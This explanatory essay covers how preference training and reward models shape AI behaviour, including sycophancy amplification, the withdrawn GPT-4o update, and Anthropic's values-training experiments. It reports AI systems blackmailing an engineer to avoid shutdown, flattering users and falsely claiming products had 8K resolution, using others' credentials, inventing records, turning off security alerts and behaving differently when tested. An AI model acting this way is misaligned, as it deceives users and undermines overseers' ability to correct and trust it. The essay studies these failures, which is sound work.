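A student that copies its labels perfectly is no worse than its teacher, but preference training can turn a mild preference among labelers into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out when this happens for answers that agree with a user's false belief, using the formula behind DPO. Ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward and τ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Agreement therefore becomes more common if and only if the average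 of e^(r/τ) is higher for the original model's agreeing answers than for its correcting ones.

If every agreeing answer has a reward of 1 and every correcting answer a reward of 0, labelers prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time. The model's behavior depends on how it behaved before this training and how hard developers train it.

| Weight of the penalty, τ | Agreement after training, from 30% | Agreement after training, from 1% |
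|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 99.6% |

A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs at first is well protected against light training but not heavy training. The simulated annotators' preference for women's names grew in the same way under DPO.

When training is light enough, the condition for agreement to increase is simply that its average reward is higher than that of correction. The average can be lower even when labelers usually prefer agreement. In the paper's counterexample, correcting answers have a reward of 0, four fifths of the agreeing answers are harmless encouragement with a reward of 1.5, and the rest are dangerous, with a reward of −7. Labelers usually prefer the encouragement to a correction but almost never prefer a dangerous answer, so they choose the agreeing answer in 65% of comparisons. Yet the average reward for agreement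 is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × (−7) = −0.2, so the learned reward penalizes agreement on average. The paper proves that this can happen even if labelers prefer agreement nearly all the time, as long as they reject the rare bad cases strongly enough.

The counterexample offers less protection than it seems to. With τ = 1, training would raise a model's rate of agreement from 30% to 61%, because it nearly eliminates the dangerous answers and makes the encouraging ones much more common. Agreement would fall only if τ were above about 25, and training with τ that high would barely change the model.

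Rare answers can also have the opposite effect. If every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, and one in 20 correcting answers has a reward of 3 while the rest have 0, training with τ = 1 increases agreement. Training with τ = 0.5 reduces it, because the lower τ gives much more weight to the few excellent corrections.

The researchers measured how often real reward models score agreeing with a user above correcting them. They used factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt from another model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number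 of samples grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and fell on the others.

These reward models favored correction on most prompts, but optimizing against them made the problem worse on a large minority. Some of the measured difference may be due to style, since the instructions that produced the agreeing answers could also have made them sound more encouraging.

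Labelers may favor agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. The paper conjectures, but does not test, that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when people judge answers to their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a related problem with this setup. Medical experts tend to ask about specialized topics and to like answers full of jargon, so a reward model may learn that everyone who asks about those topics wants jargon.

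*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also derives the smallest change that would stop training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each answer that agrees with the user. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the penalty is 1. It applies only when the user's belief is false, so developers must be able to detect agreement reliably and must already know which beliefs are false.

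## What a claim of recovered values can rest on

Suppose a company trains a model on labels like Ruth's and then reports that the model has learned what its labelers value. The report could mean that the model predicts their labels, that it does what they would approve of if they knew more, or that it has the values the company intended, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it means for the health model | Evidence that bears on it |
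|---|---|---|
| Prediction | It favors the answers that the labelers would approve | New labels from the same labelers |
| Informed approval | It gives answers that the labelers would still approve after learning the facts | Labelers' verdicts after they have looked things up or seen the results |
| Intended values | It aims at medically correct answers, even in situations nobody tested | A separate statement of what the company wants, and the model's behavior in unfamiliar situations |

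A model that earns Ruth's informed approval also gives the company what it wants. Tom's verdicts would not change if he learned the facts, so a model could earn his informed approval and still mislead patients.

### Agreement with held-out labels

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out labels, which come from the same labelers as the training data but weren't used in training. High agreement with these labels shows that the model has found a pattern and has not just memorized the training labels, but that pattern may not be the target.

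Suppose labelers approve or reject 1,000 held-out answers and make 100 errors, each time approving a confidently stated falsehood. One model has learned to copy the labelers, and another has learned the intended target.

| Model | Agrees with the labels | Is right |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the labelers | 100% | 90% |
| Has the intended target | 90% | 100% |

A developer who picks the model that agrees more with the labels picks the wrong one, and a larger test of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in that choice. Comparing dozens of training runs this way favors the run that copied the labelers' mistakes most closely. In weak-to-strong generalization, where student models outperform their teachers by not fitting some of the labels, the test would penalize that improvement.

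The test works well if the 100 mistakes are random. No model can predict which labels will be wrong, so the model with the intended target still agrees with about 90% of them. A model that approves the 100 confident falsehoods now agrees with only about 82%, because it matches the labels on 810 of the 900 answers it judges correctly and on 10 of the 100 it gets wrong. Trusted labels would also reveal the copying, since 30 answers chosen at random have a 96% chance of including at least one of the confident falsehoods.

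A second source of judgments can expose a mistake in the first. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), researchers trained language models to be both helpful and harmless, then scored them again with reward models that had not been used in training. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the trained models refused to answer questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original reward model gave these refusals high scores and the new one penalized them. The disagreement alone doesn't show which reward model is wrong, but we can tell it is the original one because we already know that questions about yogurt are harmless.

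High agreement is not even a reliable sign that a reward model will be good for training. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes two sizes of one reward model that predicted human preferences about equally well, although the larger was notably better for training other models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench2 correlated negatively with how much a reward model improved the language models trained on it. Accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted this improvement better. The researchers measured improvement with another reward model, so this result also depends on a proxy for the truth.

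### Whether labelers know what they chose

A developer could ask labelers to confirm or explain their labels, but people can be poor at this. In one psychology experiment, researchers secretly swapped the photo of the face a person had chosen for the one they had rejected, and people noticed only 13% of the swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same deception on 50 crowdworkers, who each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate.

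Participants could miss a swap without adopting the opposite preference. Their reasons clearly came from the substituted answer in 42 cases, fit the answer they originally chose in 69, and were too vague to tell in 71. The page also showed only one answer, while professional platforms often keep both in view. Participants made their choices before the swaps, so 91% is not an estimate of how many real labels are wrong. The study does suggest that a labeler's later explanation is weak evidence of what she preferred.

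Wu also tested whether developers would notice corrupted labels. He trained reward models on about 160,000 public comparisons after swapping a random share of the labels, then measured the reward margin, which is how much higher a model scores the preferred answer on average. In a model with 86 million parameters, the margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, but accuracy barely changed. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the margin halved at about 33%.

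| Share of labels swapped | Fall in the smaller model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Suppose the better of two answers wins 80% of comparisons, and we swap a fifth of the labels at random. The better answer now wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap between the two answers falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The better answer still has the higher reward, so a test that checks only which answer scores higher would not detect the change.

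A smaller margin is therefore less worrying than it seems, because if swapping labels only halved every reward, a developer could undo the damage by halving τ, the weight of the penalty for drifting. But the swaps also changed which answers the models ranked higher. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11% of answer pairs in the opposite order from a model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because nearly half of these reversals corrected a wrong prediction.

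It also matters which labels are wrong. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest left it mostly intact.

In these experiments, the test labels stayed unchanged, so the accuracy test could detect some of the damage. Ruth's mistakes would be in both the training labels and the test labels, so a model could copy every one of them without losing any accuracy.

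### Judging after seeing the results

Evidence of informed approval must come from people who have the relevant information. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot can see each product's features but the shopper can't, so a shopper who rates the conversation immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The chatbot can earn a higher rating by making that guess more optimistic.

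The researchers used a large language model to play the shoppers. A purchase that didn't meet the shopper's requirement had a utility of −1, and buying nothing had a utility of 0. A suitable purchase had a utility of up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product's. While a chatbot was being trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily but true utility fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot told a shopper who wanted an 8K television that two of the models had that resolution, when none did.

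Other chatbots were trained on ratings that the simulated shoppers gave after seeing what they had bought. Satisfaction and utility rose together, and a chatbot trained this way correctly stated that none of the televisions was 8K. The method also improved both measures in a study with human participants. The outcomes were simulated too, but the simulation did not depend on what the chatbot had claimed, so exaggerating no longer raised the ratings.

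This is good evidence that immediate approval and informed approval can differ, and that better information can bring them together. The researchers could measure the difference because they had written the shoppers' requirements. With real customers, a developer has to decide which outcomes to show and how long to wait before asking, since a customer who likes a diet after a week may judge it differently after a year.

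### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI met this problem at a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

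Before the update's release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the favorable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

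The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The trial could not independently check the new reward signal because both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, they will do so in both training and the trial. The expert testers were more useful because they compared the model with OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

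OpenAI's account of the causes was an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much harm the ratings did. The ratings also don't show what users wanted. Some users may have liked the flattery at first and later regretted following the advice, as Ruth would regret approving a falsehood. Others may have wanted a flattering chatbot, just as Tom wants confident answers. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help the first group. Its only reason to disappoint the second group was its own statement of intent.

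### Training on cases and on reasons

Written intentions like OpenAI's give developers something other than labels to test a model against. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* similarly describes the values and behavior the company wants its Claude models to have, and acknowledges that training may not always produce them.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of teaching these values. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI system behaved well. They then tried responses that explained the ethical reasons for behaving well. Finally, they tried a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI system advised them.

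| Training data | Size, in tokens | Bad behavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, with good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good on this test, but training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce bad behavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits. Claude had rewritten each advice answer to fit the constitution more closely, and when the researchers left out this step, bad behavior on the main test rose to 19%.

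The largest set of test-like dilemmas also included reasons, so reasons can't fully explain the better audit results. The advice data may have helped partly because it was so different from the test. The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, which together cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

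The researchers also tried selecting the training examples with the model that Anthropic used to predict preferences. This worked even worse than selecting examples only for good behavior. They think the preference model, like Claude, had not learned what good behavior looked like in these dilemmas. Most of the relevant training at the time was on ordinary chats, in which the AI system had no tools and took no actions. A model can predict labels well in familiar situations and still judge behavior poorly in unfamiliar ones.

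These results bear on the claim about intended values because the researchers used the constitution as their standard and tested situations unlike the training data. They are evidence that some training makes a model behave as its makers intended in more situations. They are not evidence of what labelers would approve with better information, since nobody asked the labelers. They also don't prove that Claude has the intended values. Some of the trained models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. A gap of this kind remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

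Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods generalize much better than others, mostly in experiments on older and smaller models, while Lindsey described how such training often turns out. A developer who claims that training instilled certain values therefore needs evidence from the model in question, and can't rely on a similar method's success elsewhere.

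Better scores on many tests would give limited support to a claim of recovered values. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude agents trained models to avoid ten kinds of failure, including deception and privacy violations, and improved scores on public benchmarks for all ten without reducing the models' abilities. But Anthropic cautioned that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world behavior, and it had not tested whether the gains would last through extensive training on other tasks.

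### Whether good behavior is enough

Someone might reply that a model's values don't matter as long as it behaves well. Patients need correct answers, and it makes no difference to them whether the model cares about correctness, approval or nothing. Saying that a model has values may be only a convenient way of describing it.

A model that behaved well in every situation it ever met would leave nothing to worry about. The objection therefore succeeds for narrow tasks, such as correcting spelling, where developers can get close enough to testing every situation. It also succeeds where each output is easy to check, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests.

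We have seen a more general system's behavior in only some of the situations that matter, and we attribute values to it partly to predict what it will do in the rest. Suppose the held-out test had left out the 100 confident falsehoods. The model that copied the labelers and the model with the intended target would both have scored 100%, and their answers would have differed only once patients started asking questions. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling a blackmail test, and the model almost never chose blackmail in that test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas.

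OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also says that nobody can test a model in every situation, and describes three partial substitutes. Fixed tests show whether known problems are getting better or worse, but a model may recognize a test and behave differently. Monitoring real use covers more varied tasks but can miss rare failures. AI agents can also search for situations in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI's agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones.

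Models sometimes behave better in real use than in tests, which is the opposite of what we might expect. In one study, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though their exact scores were not reliable.

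Monitoring can also describe what a model seems to value in ordinary use. For *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), Anthropic analyzed 300,000 conversations and placed Claude's responses on four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigor. Such monitoring could show a developer that a new model is warmer than the last one, but not whether it would stay honest if honesty put it at a disadvantage.

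Interpreting any of this evidence raises the same problem about the model that we had with the labeler, which is how to tell a mistake from a different goal. One OpenAI agent turned off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. According to OpenAI, the agent thought the instruction covered the alerts. An agent that wanted to avoid monitoring might have done the same thing. To test which it was, we could clarify what the user meant and see whether the agent turned the alerts back on, but an agent that wanted to look obedient would do that too. Researchers can also examine the model's internals, which is one reason Lindsey's team is working on misbehavior that a model never mentions in its written reasoning.

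### Whether there is a fact about what labelers wanted

The other objection is that there may be nothing to recover, because the labeler may have had no definite goal until someone asked her to choose. Wu favors a view of this kind, drawing on psychologists who argue that people construct many of their preferences while answering rather than recalling them. He also cites experiments in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote.

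Language models that serve as labelers can give judgments that are just as unstable. Wu asked 13 of them to choose between two answers, then told them the answer they had rejected was much better and they should reconsider. The median model switched 91% of the time. We could take either choice as what the model "really" preferred.

This objection is probably right about some labels. If a labeler prefers the longer answer on Monday and the shorter one on Tuesday, and has no reason to prefer either, she may have no settled preference about length. The objection is much less convincing about Ruth, who would withdraw her approval of the falsehood about antibiotics whether she learned the truth from a doctor, a leaflet or a clinical trial. If someone would reach the same verdict after being informed in different fair ways, that is good evidence of a stable preference. Even in Wu's experiment,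 more than a third of the people who missed a swap gave reasons that fit their original choice.

A developer can find out which labels are stable by asking the same people again, with different wording and different information, and reporting how often their verdicts change. When the verdicts change a lot, informed approval depends on how the developer asks, so the developer has to specify which way of asking the claim is based on.

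The objection also does not support a claim that training recovered the labelers' values. If no fact settles whether labelers wanted longer answers, a model cannot have learned from them whether they did. A company that trains its model to write longer answers has then made that choice itself and should defend it on its merits.
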